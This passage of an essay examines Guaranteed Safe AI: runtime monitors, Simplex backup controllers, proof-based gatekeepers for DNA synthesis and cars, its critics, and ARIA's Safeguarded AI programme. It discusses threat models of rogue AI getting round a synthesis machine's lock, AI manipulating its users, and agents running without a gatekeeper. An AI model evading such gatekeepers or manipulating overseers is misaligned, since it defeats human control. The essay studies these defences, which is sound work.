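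The proposal also includes runtime monitors, like the one that could have given a warning about the tank's blocked drain. They are useful because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can detect some of the cases where it isn't. A critic who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape replied to Ammann that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, but people who hear "guaranteed" may not expect a system to need a monitor.

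An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next, and switching off the controller of a car on a motorway is not safe. The Simplex architecture, an older method from control engineering, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that can take over. Engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is often difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each backup plan while the system runs.

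At every step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds a series of commands that should then bring the system to safety. A decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

In an invented example, a cart moves towards a wall 10 metres away at 2 metres per second. At the start of each second it can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second, and it travels at the new speed for that second. The main controller is faulty and always commands the cart to speed up. Each backup plan is to brake until the cart stops.

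| Second | Result of speeding up once and then braking | Decision | Cart afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops 4 m from the wall | Speed up | 7 m away at 3 m/s |
| 2 | Hits the wall | Brake, following the stored plan | 5 m away at 2 m/s |
| 3 | Hits the wall | Brake, following the stored plan | 4 m away at 1 m/s |
| 4 | Stops 1 m from the wall | Speed up | 2 m away at 2 m/s |

The cart never hits the wall, because the module always has a plan that ends with the cart at rest. Mehmood and colleagues prove more generally that if the system starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. If a check takes too long, the module follows the stored plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks controlled 15 F-16 fighters as they flew across a circle. Two of the fighters collided without the decision module, but all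 of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will do anything useful, since a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it. Its guarantee also depends on an accurate model. Suppose the rails are wet and the cart's brakes have only half their normal effect. After the first second, the cart is 7 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second. Even braking as hard as it can, it hits the wall four seconds later. A monitor would detect the weak brakes after one second of braking, too late to prevent the collision.

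The main plan and the backup plan fail together here because the module checked both against the same model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a backup system should have its own world model with weaker assumptions. If the module had allowed for wet rails from the start, it would have prevented the cart from speeding up in the first second.

### Checking a plan instead of finding one

McCarthy's advice taker had to find its plan by deduction, which exposed it to the combinatorial explosion. In a Guaranteed Safe AI system, a learned program finds the plan, and logic is needed only to check it. This is a major advantage, but it doesn't eliminate the explosion. If the environment can respond in twenty ways at each of ten steps, a plan can unfold in about ten trillion ways, and the proof has to cover all of them. Bounds make this manageable because one inequality can cover every response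 at once.

Guaranteed Safe AI also requires less complete knowledge than logic-based AI did. An advice taker needed a great deal of knowledge because it might never find a plan if an important fact was missing. A verifier can withhold approval when it lacks a fact, so its knowledge must be sound but need not be complete. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model can't forecast whether the temperature will be 20 or 30, but if its prediction is true, it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees won't melt.

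But Guaranteed Safe AI has to meet a much stricter standard of soundness than McCarthy did. His plan for reaching the airport could ignore flat tyres, as could later plans in non-monotonic logic. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification. Meeting this standard means sometimes refusing safe actions, whereas the logicists accepted some false conclusions so that their programs could act.

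Guaranteed Safe AI also makes uncertainty easier to inspect. A doctor using MYCIN could not tell when its formula counted the same evidence several times. In the electricity example, someone has to state whether surges and breakdowns are independent, and a regulator can challenge the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an important benefit because it gives the public a say in which risks to accept.

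Finally, Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require people to write all the knowledge by hand, as Cyc's staff did for decades. Dalrymple and colleagues think handwritten models may be impossible for something as complicated as the world economy. They suggest that language models could write world models as programs, or that a learning system could weigh many scientific theories at once by the evidence for each. One test of a learned model would be whether it gives enough weight to the models in the scientific literature.

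### The bitter lesson

This last difference matters most for the objection that Guaranteed Safe AI repeats an old mistake. In a short essay on 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and then held back progress (Sutton, 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*). General methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually did much better.

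Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The program relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that, because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in simple ideas about things like space and objects and instead build agents that can make discoveries.

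A world model contains what people have discovered. If Sutton is right, such models will fall further behind learned systems. An AI will then propose actions that are safe for reasons the model is too crude to represent, and the verifier will reject them.

Ammann replies that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics but not against symbolic methods in general. Anything that improves with more computing power is fine, and AI systems that help to write models and find proofs rely on learning and search. Dalrymple (2024) quotes the essay with approval in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme. He wants people to design a language in which AI and human experts can together write many descriptions of the kinds of things in the world, rather than list them all themselves, as the pioneers of logic-based AI hoped to do. Differential equations are such a language,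 since they can describe planets or epidemics equally well.

The reply is convincing for proofs. A learning system can use a proof checker to test whether it has succeeded, so more computing power leads to more proofs, as the results of 2026 confirm. World models are harder because there is no similar check on whether a model is sound. A computer can score a model by how well it predicts the data, but if a valve never opened while the data were being collected, leaving it out of the model won't affect the score. More computing power will therefore produce models that fit the data better but may still omit the valve.

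Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a readable model may be enough, because a world model is more like the rules of chess than a strategy for playing well, and the rules are much simpler. This fits Sutton's own example, since the program that beat Kasparov also used rules that people had written down. The losing approach in chess relied on human advice about how to play. The argument should also work for a warehouse or an electricity grid, where engineers know most of the rules. But in speech recognition, the losing approach relied on a human description of how speech works, and nobody has found a short set of rules for that. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind and considers the approach promising for grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

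Even where there are rules, people have to be able to read them. Ammann doesn't want AI to write world models without supervision, because it might make mistakes or deliberately leave something out. She writes that the models should ideally remain "fully human auditable", and Dalrymple also requires teams of people to audit them. But cheaper computing doesn't make human auditors faster. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, a later plan for the same programme, describes tools that let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work. If those agents write a hundred times as many models, people have a hundred times as much to audit. AI can help by pointing out surprising consequences or finding simpler models, but then the auditors depend on AI to show them what to check.

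The builders can keep a model short by using wide bounds, which preserves soundness but makes the verifier reject more actions. Suppose a learned controller finds that a power line can safely carry 20% more current on windy days because the wind cools it. If the readable model leaves out the wind, the verifier will hold the line to its old limit. The grid stays safe, but its owner loses money every windy day, while a competitor without a verifier can use the extra capacity. Keeping the model readable will cost more as learned controllers get better at finding such opportunities.

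## Screening DNA synthesis: the dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Advocates of provable safety have also used DNA synthesis as an example, which is much harder to model than a power grid. A DNA synthesis machine takes a sequence of letters and makes the molecule they describe. Laboratories use these machines for ordinary research, but someone with help from an advanced AI might use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues described a machine that makes a sequence only if a proof shows that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

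The difficulty is that "harmful use" depends on what happens in human bodies and on what the buyer plans to do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's defence of the approach, names Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques as the two most substantial. Both critics object to this example.

### Dickson's five objections

Dickson argued in 2024 that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that its advocates in AI safety were ignoring them. He listed five:

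1. Proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. At best, people will get guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves, over short periods.
2. The most worrying threats, such as new pathogens and misinformation, are too complex to model.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a human body, and nobody can collect enough.
4. AI won't help much with these problems until it is superintelligent, which would be too late.
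5. Nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof without intensive and continual physical inspections.

Dickson supported the first objection with the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to search for errors in the design of a computer system that guided the landing. Their result didn't rule out a faulty transistor, let alone guarantee a safe descent. Dickson reported that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

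He drew on biology for the second and third. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show all its effects. A Google team had mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

These figures show that nobody can simulate a whole person, but that matters only if simulation is the only way to establish safety. It is harder to answer Dickson's point that nobody has a proof that a drone can't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money with or without advanced AI.

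His fourth objection has held up better in some parts than in others. He expected AI to help with proofs, and it has since written millions of lines of them. His doubts were about models and specifications, and a proof checker still can't establish that a model is true.

### From known physics to a usable model

Omohundro replied to Dickson that the necessary physics already exists. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together agree with every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electron volts. Engineers also have precise models of fluids, metals and circuits, and some researchers are translating these models into Lean.

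One critic answered that a theory of particles doesn't provide a theory of bridges or cells. The approximations that connect the two levels differ for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and engineers often measure the higher level directly. They also build in wide margins to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would not know what kinds of ice form under pressure. Another participant agreed with Omohundro about the physics and thought that a computer with unlimited power running the known equations would correctly predict water's freezing point, but he added that the critic was probably right about formal verification.

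So the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. A verifier needs a short model with a known margin of error, and correct laws of physics help only if someone can derive such a model from them.

Omohundro gave a case where this is easy, a weight on a spring. The sum of its two kinds of energy stays constant:

    energy = ½ × stiffness × distance² + ½ × mass × speed²

Suppose a 1-kilogram weight is attached to a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Someone pulls the weight 0.1 metres from its resting point and lets go. The system then has 0.5 joules of energy. From this we can work out, without simulating the motion, that the weight will never be more than 0.1 metres from its resting point or move faster than 1 metre per second. Friction doesn't change these limits, because it only removes energy.

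A critic doubted that anything so neat exists for a brain or a large neural network, but Ammann thinks something like it exists for viruses.

### Is the coarse test sound?

A virus can't infect people unless it can enter human cells. Ammann proposes to model that one step and ignore the rest of the body. The test wouldn't predict how ill anyone would become. It would be an overapproximation, because it would treat every virus that might get in as dangerous, including harmless ones. The argument is short:

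    Premise 1:   a virus can infect people only if it can
                 enter human cells
    Premise 2:   a virus that passes the test cannot enter
                 human cells
    Conclusion:  a virus that passes the test cannot infect people

This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for a simulated body. It also weakens his objection about starting conditions, since a bound can hold for every person without anyone measuring each of them.

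But the proof's conclusion is about infection, while the specification is about harm. The proof therefore needs another premise, that a sequence can harm people only by infecting them, which Dickson had already pointed out is false. The verifier would need a separate test for each other route to harm, and a premise that the list of routes is complete. This is the qualification problem again, since no biologist can be sure of having thought of every way a molecule can do damage.

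The second premise is also a claim about the world. It depends on a calculation of how molecules interact, and if that calculation wrongly indicates that a dangerous sequence is safe, the sequence will pass.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that a proof of safety for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that biologists don't yet know what much of our own genetic material does. His estimate overstates the case against Ammann's test, because a bound can be true even if nobody understands all the underlying biology. This ignorance matters much more for the claim that no other routes exist, because that claim covers the parts nobody understands.

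A small error rate isn't good enough either. Suppose, for illustration, that the test catches 99.9% of dangerous designs. A single dangerous design then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. If an AI submits 1,000 of them and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 63%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. The bound therefore has to hold for every sequence, not just on average.

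Omohundro and his critics had a similar argument about bridges. He said that there are about five million of them, that they rarely fall down, and that Lean could prove that a new design follows the engineers' rules. A critic replied that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still falls. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, so he wants stronger models. But it is hard to know when a model is strong enough, because most of the evidence that engineering models are reliable comes from cases where nobody was trying to exploit their errors.

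Ammann accepts that her test would also refuse useful sequences, including some gene therapies. She suggests building a library of countermeasures and refusing only sequences that have no countermeasure, but admits this is too hard at present. It would also change what the guarantee must cover. If the machine makes a dangerous sequence because a treatment exists, safety depends on someone detecting an outbreak and delivering the treatment in time, so the world model has to include hospitals and supply chains.

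The library would be a hazard too, because it would tell a thief which sequences are dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe checking safeguards for new hazards as a normal part of safety engineering. If engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then ask what happens when that system fails, and they repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards.

### Machines that obey a list

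Omohundro later gave the example a much narrower meaning. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he wrote that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board had approved a list of sequences. The task was to prove that nobody, including a rogue AI, could make the machine produce anything else, not to build software that decides which sequences are safe. Critics had some reason to read the example more broadly, since the 2023 paper described AI that would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

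Another defender of the proposals pointed to a different narrow goal, which is to prove that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. The three versions compare like this:

| Rule for the machine | What someone has to prove | What happens to a sequence nobody has considered |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences with a proof of low risk | The sequence is unlikely to do harm by any route | Refused, unless a proof succeeds |
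| Make only sequences on an approved list | Nobody can get around the list | Refused |
| Make anything except sequences on a forbidden list | Nobody can get around the list | Made |

The last column matters most because nearly all possible sequences will never be on any list. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰, sequences of just 100 letters. A machine with a forbidden list could stop someone from copying a known pathogen, but it offers no protection against a new one, which is what people fear an AI might design. A machine with an approved list protects against new pathogens as long as the board makes no mistakes, but every researcher with a new idea has to wait for the board.

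With either list, people decide what is harmful, and the proof shows only that the machine follows their decisions. Researchers already know how to prove this kind of property. The machine would accept an order only if it carried the board's digital signature, and verifying that check is much like the work on seL4 or the quadcopter.

Unlike the quadcopter's attackers, the owner of a synthesis machine can physically open it. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. The proof then depends on a model of all the ways to tamper with the device. That list is still open-ended, but it is far more manageable than a list of all the ways to harm a human being.

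Dickson's fifth objection also applies here. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, and agrees that people would still have to trust the hardware. VIPER is a reason for caution, because its manufacturers apparently worked from different documents than the ones Cohn had verified. Someone would have to inspect the machines, but inspectors know much more about circuit boards than about every possible effect of a molecule. The lock also does nothing about machines people already own that don't have one.

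### Flaws in other people's systems

A programmer who strongly supports proof-carrying code raised another objection in the debate over Dickson's critique. It is one thing to prove that a program is secure and quite another to prove that it is harmless:

    Secure:    for every input, program P still meets
               P's own specification
    Harmless:  for every other system S, and everything that
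               P might send to S, S still meets S's specification

Proving that P is secure requires only a model of P, while proving that it is harmless requires a model of every system it might ever contact, including flaws that nobody has found yet. His example was an old database server on the internet. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in it, and nothing in P's code would look suspicious. He thought DNA raised the same problem in a much harder form.

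The best reply is to shift the burden of proof to the servers' owners. If each owner proves that their server withstands every possible input, then P can't break any of the servers, and P's author doesn't need to know they exist. Similarly, Omohundro's main goal is to rebuild software, hardware and other infrastructure so that AI attacks can't succeed. The 2026 proofs about software libraries make part of this more realistic than it was when he wrote.

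This solution works only for things that people can rebuild. Nobody can redesign the human body to meet a specification, so whoever controls the DNA synthesis machine remains responsible for safety.

### Self-driving cars

Dickson also used self-driving cars as evidence. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

The dispute over guarantees about the physical world exists even though formal models are available. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) sought to set minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* later presented driving as a realistic near-term use of provable safety, without arguing that the approach would solve AI safety in general.

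A much simplified rule for following another car shows what such a model can do. Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car in front can brake by at most 8 metres per second every second. The car behind takes one second to react and can then brake by at least 6. A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so

    car behind:    30 + 30²/12  =  105 metres
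    car in front:       30²/16  =  about 56 metres
    gap needed:                    about 49 metres

If the car behind keeps a gap of at least 49 metres and brakes as hard as the proof assumes, it provably can't hit the car in front. If it is on a wet patch and can slow at only 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes on dry road, it needs about 86 metres and will crash if the gap is 49.

A reader raised this kind of case in reply to the post, rejecting the idea that cars following the formal rules would crash only if their sensors were broken. The reader argued that the road may be more slippery than the car's software estimates, that the software may misread the layout of the road even when the sensors work perfectly, and that an obstacle may force cars to leave the road for a few metres.

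Some researchers have partly addressed this by splitting the guarantee in two. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that combines a proof that the vehicle is safe as long as its neural network's errors stay within certain bounds with statistical evidence of how far a given network meets those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. As with the engineer's tank, researchers can measure whether the bounds hold, but only in the conditions they test.

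Dickson is therefore right that nobody can prove a car won't crash, but the proofs may still be useful. He expected formal verification to help make cars safer and save lives.

### Safety in an open world

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most general objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved." In his view, such a proof would require a perfect account of what we don't know, which is impossible. Even the engineer with the tank, who allowed for valves she had never heard of, had to assume a limit on their total flow. In an open world, something nobody has imagined can always break such an assumption.

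Ammann answers that a specification can list the conditions a particular system must avoid without defining safety in general. A backup controller, as in the black-box Simplex design, can take over before the system reaches those conditions. AI tools could also search a specification for gaps. These measures reduce the number of assumptions but don't eliminate them. Her better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that under her approach they would at least be written down where people can challenge them.

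Hatfield-Dodds isn't convinced that writing them down is worth the effort. He isn't opposed to formal methods, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to search for inputs that break their code. But he argues that a world model and a verifier only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Smith had argued much the same about the early-warning radar. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

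Bloomfield and Rushby report that nuclear plants rely on limits for pressure, temperature and flow, which don't require detailed measurements of the reactor core. That supports Ammann's claim that a coarse model can be enough. But engineers set those limits after searching for hazards, which takes human skill and experience.

They also warn against defining a system too narrowly. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it doesn't certify software separately, because a program is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular aircraft with a particular job. By this standard, a proof about a synthesis machine means little until someone has also described the laboratory, its staff and its customers, including those who use the machine in ways its designers never intended.

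### What the defenders concede

Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Dickson had made a similar point about misinformation. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so nobody would know whose minds to model, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

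She also excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group. For example, an electricity company can predict the demand of a million households quite well without knowing when any one of them will switch on the kettle. Domains with chaotic dynamics are also a poor fit. The approach would contain a powerful AI that people don't trust, so that they could still get useful work out of it. It isn't meant to give the AI good goals.

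Ammann assumes an upper limit on how capable that AI is. It could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, but couldn't discover new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that could discover them that way might find effects that no existing world model allows for.

Even within these limits, human psychology is a problem. Ammann thinks the AI may be able to manipulate the people who use it. One commenter asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of a human mind. Another suggested assuming that messages below a certain number of bits can't manipulate anyone, but admitted that nobody knows the right number.

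Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they explain why the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they explain why it is important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. He also dismissed the idea that anyone could produce sound models precise enough to be useful, called the whole proposal "vaporware", and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought this unfair because the paper that named the approach was less than a year old.

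In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that restricting AI to narrow tools would last, because someone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that requests the best next action, carries it out and repeats. Omohundro answers that every action should have to pass a gatekeeper that checks a proof. That would work for agents whose actions go through a gatekeeper, but someone who runs a capable model on their own computer can leave it out.

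Ammann replied to the complaint about importance by arguing that narrow applications could still matter a great deal if they protect power grids, water supplies and software from attack. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be excellent, but said it "is not really an AI safety agenda". Other commenters disagreed with him. If a hostile government can steal an AI company's most capable model, it won't matter how carefully the company planned to use it.

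## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, was already funding a demonstration when Hatfield-Dodds asked for one. ARIA funds research that it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Within two years ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first.

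### The 2024 plan

In his first thesis, ARIA's term for a programme plan, Dalrymple aimed for a working demonstration of an AI system in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials. The system had to outperform existing operations and cope better when things went wrong, and the field had to be one where its full use would be worth billions of pounds.

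He called the method a "gatekeeper". In outline, it works like this:

1. AI models read scientific papers and data, question experts, and propose changes to a world model and a safety specification. People review every change, as programmers review changes to code.
2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a formally verified program checks the proof.
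4. If the proof is valid, the controller goes into use.

Dalrymple wanted the AI in the first step to be only about as capable as a person, but allowed far more capable AI in the later steps. This makes sense because a program can check a proof but can't check whether a world model is complete.

One of his examples of a specification concerns harm that the AI itself causes:

    the chance that someone comes to harm with the AI in control
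    who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing
    must be less than 1 in 10,000

Suppose a model of a power grid has 100,000 equally likely futures. If the AI does nothing, blackouts harm people in 500 of them. If the AI is in control, people come to harm in only 20, but those people would otherwise have been fine. The chance that the AI causes harm is then 1 in 5,000, so it fails, although it prevents nearly all the harm. Someone also has to define "doing nothing". If it means that nobody balances the grid, most people would suffer blackouts anyway, and almost any AI would pass.

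Dalrymple chose fields whose main processes scientists already understood and could measure, and where small errors in the starting conditions would not make the predictions useless. These criteria rule out the cases that Dickson thought impossible, such as a new virus in a human body. The fields were supposed to be difficult because they had many interacting parts, which computers can help with.

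The demonstration was also meant to change how the world deploys AI. Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was a scientific consensus that people could restrict frontier AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees and still build adequate defences against rogue AI in less than 15 years. If the restricted systems also yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, he thought rival powers could reach a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that none of them would gain by abandoning alone. He derived this from a simplified model of their choices, and a real government might well doubt that its rivals were complying.

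### The pivot

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning parts of the gatekeeper, but it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the skills ARIA was about to pay for. He told colleagues that he would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

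This was a good forecast, at least for proofs. Less than a year later, Claude, a general-purpose model, had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, the strand of the programme that builds the modelling language, the proof checker and their supporting software.

In early 2026, ARIA also changed the applications strand. It let existing projects finish but dropped the planned second call, which was for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) had announced nine teams for the strand, two of them from Oxford. One of the programme's application teams, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

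According to ARIA's programme page, the original aim was to show a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than offering it to everyone through a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved wrong. In the second thesis, from May 2026, Nora Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann had by then taken over from Dalrymple, who had led the programme for almost three years (ARIA, 2026). Dalrymple had also pointed out that work on software gives faster feedback, which mattered more now that he expected AI to change society sooner.

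The programme gave up its planned demonstrations on physical systems and chose a field where the model is much easier to write. ARIA has not said that the physical world proved too hard to model, and its stated reasons are enough to explain the decision. It also considered extending a few of the most successful physical projects, and the second thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The programme therefore seems to have stopped before it had tested whether a gatekeeper could run something like a power grid. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration is still unanswered for physical systems.

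### Why cybersecurity is easier to model

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, dated May 20, 2026, argues explicitly that cybersecurity is different because the ways to carry out a "pure cyber" attack are limited and can, in principle, all be described. It defines these as attacks that work by sending bits through wires. If engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it never does anything else, attackers have no such attack left to find.

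Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet. If the firewall accepts packets of up to 1,500 bytes, the number of possible packets has more than 3,600 digits, but the model can include them all because each is a string of bits. The engineer with the tank had no comparable way to describe everything that might let water in.

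The argument works only because ARIA defines pure cyber narrowly. The definition excludes attacks made possible by a worker who reveals a password, connects a laptop behind the firewall or misconfigures the firewall, since these can let an attacker in without sending the firewall any unexpected packets. It also excludes tampering with software before delivery and attacks that use physical effects such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates in its call that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even within that share, the models needed for verification are often missing. Manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, whose ambiguities emerge when two versions of the processor behave differently.

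ARIA therefore pays for attacks as well as proofs. Each project runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. The red team can watch all of the development and verification. The arrangement resembles DARPA's tests on the quadcopter and the helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that DARPA programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

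ARIA offered £20 million in the call and expected to fund three to six blue teams. By the autumn it had chosen eight projects and raised the sum to £22 million, according to its programme page. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. The first projects were due to start in September 2026 and can run until November 2027, so it is too early to judge them. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals for more projects.

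### A common language for models

The tooling strand has the more ambitious aim of creating a single formal language for describing almost any system. Engineers already have many modelling languages, such as differential equations for quantities that change smoothly and Markov processes for systems that jump at random between states. Real systems mix these behaviours. A power grid has smoothly varying currents, switches that are on or off, random breakdowns and, increasingly, neural networks. Ammann wants a "meta-ontology", a common foundation in which experts can define and combine their own modelling languages, because picking one existing language would limit what people could model.

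She is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together. It treats circuits, programs and many other structures as diagrams of objects connected according to rules. If two models are both diagrams of this kind, researchers can use general theorems to determine when it is valid to join them and what remains true of the result.

Dalrymple's first thesis mentions a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. Here is how two models might combine in that case, with invented numbers:

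    Epidemic model:  at most 60% of workers stay at home
    Link:            demand ≤ 20 + 10 × (share at home) gigawatts
    Grid model:      no overload while demand ≤ 28 gigawatts

    Result:          demand ≤ 26 gigawatts, so no overload

Each model can use its own mathematics, and nobody has to simulate an epidemic and a power grid together. If a new variant of the disease raises the share at home to 90%, the limit on demand becomes 29 gigawatts and the proof fails. The software should be able to detect this without rechecking either model from scratch. But the grid's repair crews may also be at home, and the combined model omits this effect unless someone adds a second link.

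The language must also handle systems with infinitely many states. Both theses require only that the set of states be σ-compact, which roughly means that a list of bounded pieces can cover it. For instance, the ranges from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on cover all possible temperatures. Solvers like those for ACAS Xu work on bounded regions, so Dalrymple hoped to use logic to reduce a question about an unbounded system to a finite number of questions about bounded ones.

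ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory and asked the researchers to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. That definition was still an aim in May 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven projects had closed by September and at least eleven were still active.

### Codd's tables

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this plan to the relational model, which the IBM computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. Programs at the time often depended on how a computer stored its data. Codd proposed presenting all data as tables, so that people could request data without describing how to find it. SQL, the language that grew out of this idea, works equally well for a payroll or a library catalogue because it contains no facts about wages or books.

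Just as a database can refuse to store an order from a customer who isn't in its customer table, ARIA's planned platform could refuse to store a new controller that came without a valid proof. Many AI agents could work on copies of the same model at once, and when their changes conflicted, the platform would identify the rule that the combined changes broke.

ARIA's platform couldn't check that a model describes the real grid. Similarly, a database can check that every customer has an address, but not that the customer lives there.

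### How the language differs from Cyc

Cyc also aimed to describe everything in one formal framework, and people in both projects expected machines to take over more of the writing. Like Cyc's developers, ARIA's researchers face a trade-off between expressive languages and fast reasoning. They want a very general language that supports many kinds of certificates, including learned ones, each suited to a particular kind of question. This approach resembles Cyc's use of special-purpose reasoners.

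But Cyc's staff had to decide what kinds of things exist, arrange them in a shared hierarchy and then enter millions of assertions about them. ARIA's researchers are defining a language for writing models, and whoever needs a model decides what goes in it. An engineer modelling a grid doesn't have to enter facts about animals or agree with a biologist about how to classify them. The language could be useful even if it were used to write only one good model of a single grid.

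A general language is a real advantage, but Cyc had one too, CycL, and most of the project's 2,000 person-years went into writing down knowledge in it. ARIA's approach divides that work into separate applications, most of which need only a small part of what Cyc's staff tried to write down.

Some of Cyc's problem returns when people join models. In the lockdown example, the epidemic model's "share at home" might include people who always work from home, while the link to the grid treats them all as people who normally travel to an office. The numbers would fit together, but the result could still be wrong. The more models people combine, the more they have to agree on what their terms mean. Cyc's shared hierarchy was supposed to provide that agreement once for everyone.

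### Where the trust goes

Ammann writes that as machines produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People still have to get these right for a real system, which she describes as "genuinely hard" in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter about the cybersecurity call.

Part of the programme therefore concerns the people who check specifications. Ammann wants tools that help them work out what they require and show them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also wants ways for the public to help decide which risks are acceptable. A regulator who receives a proof needs some assurance that it is about the system actually in use, which was Dickson's last objection.

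The second thesis allows a weaker goal for models of the climate, epidemics or the economy. Where scientists don't know the causes well enough, verification may have to show that a model is consistent instead of correct. Checking an epidemic model for consistency can help scientists find contradictions in their assumptions, but it can't guarantee that a policy based on the model is safe.

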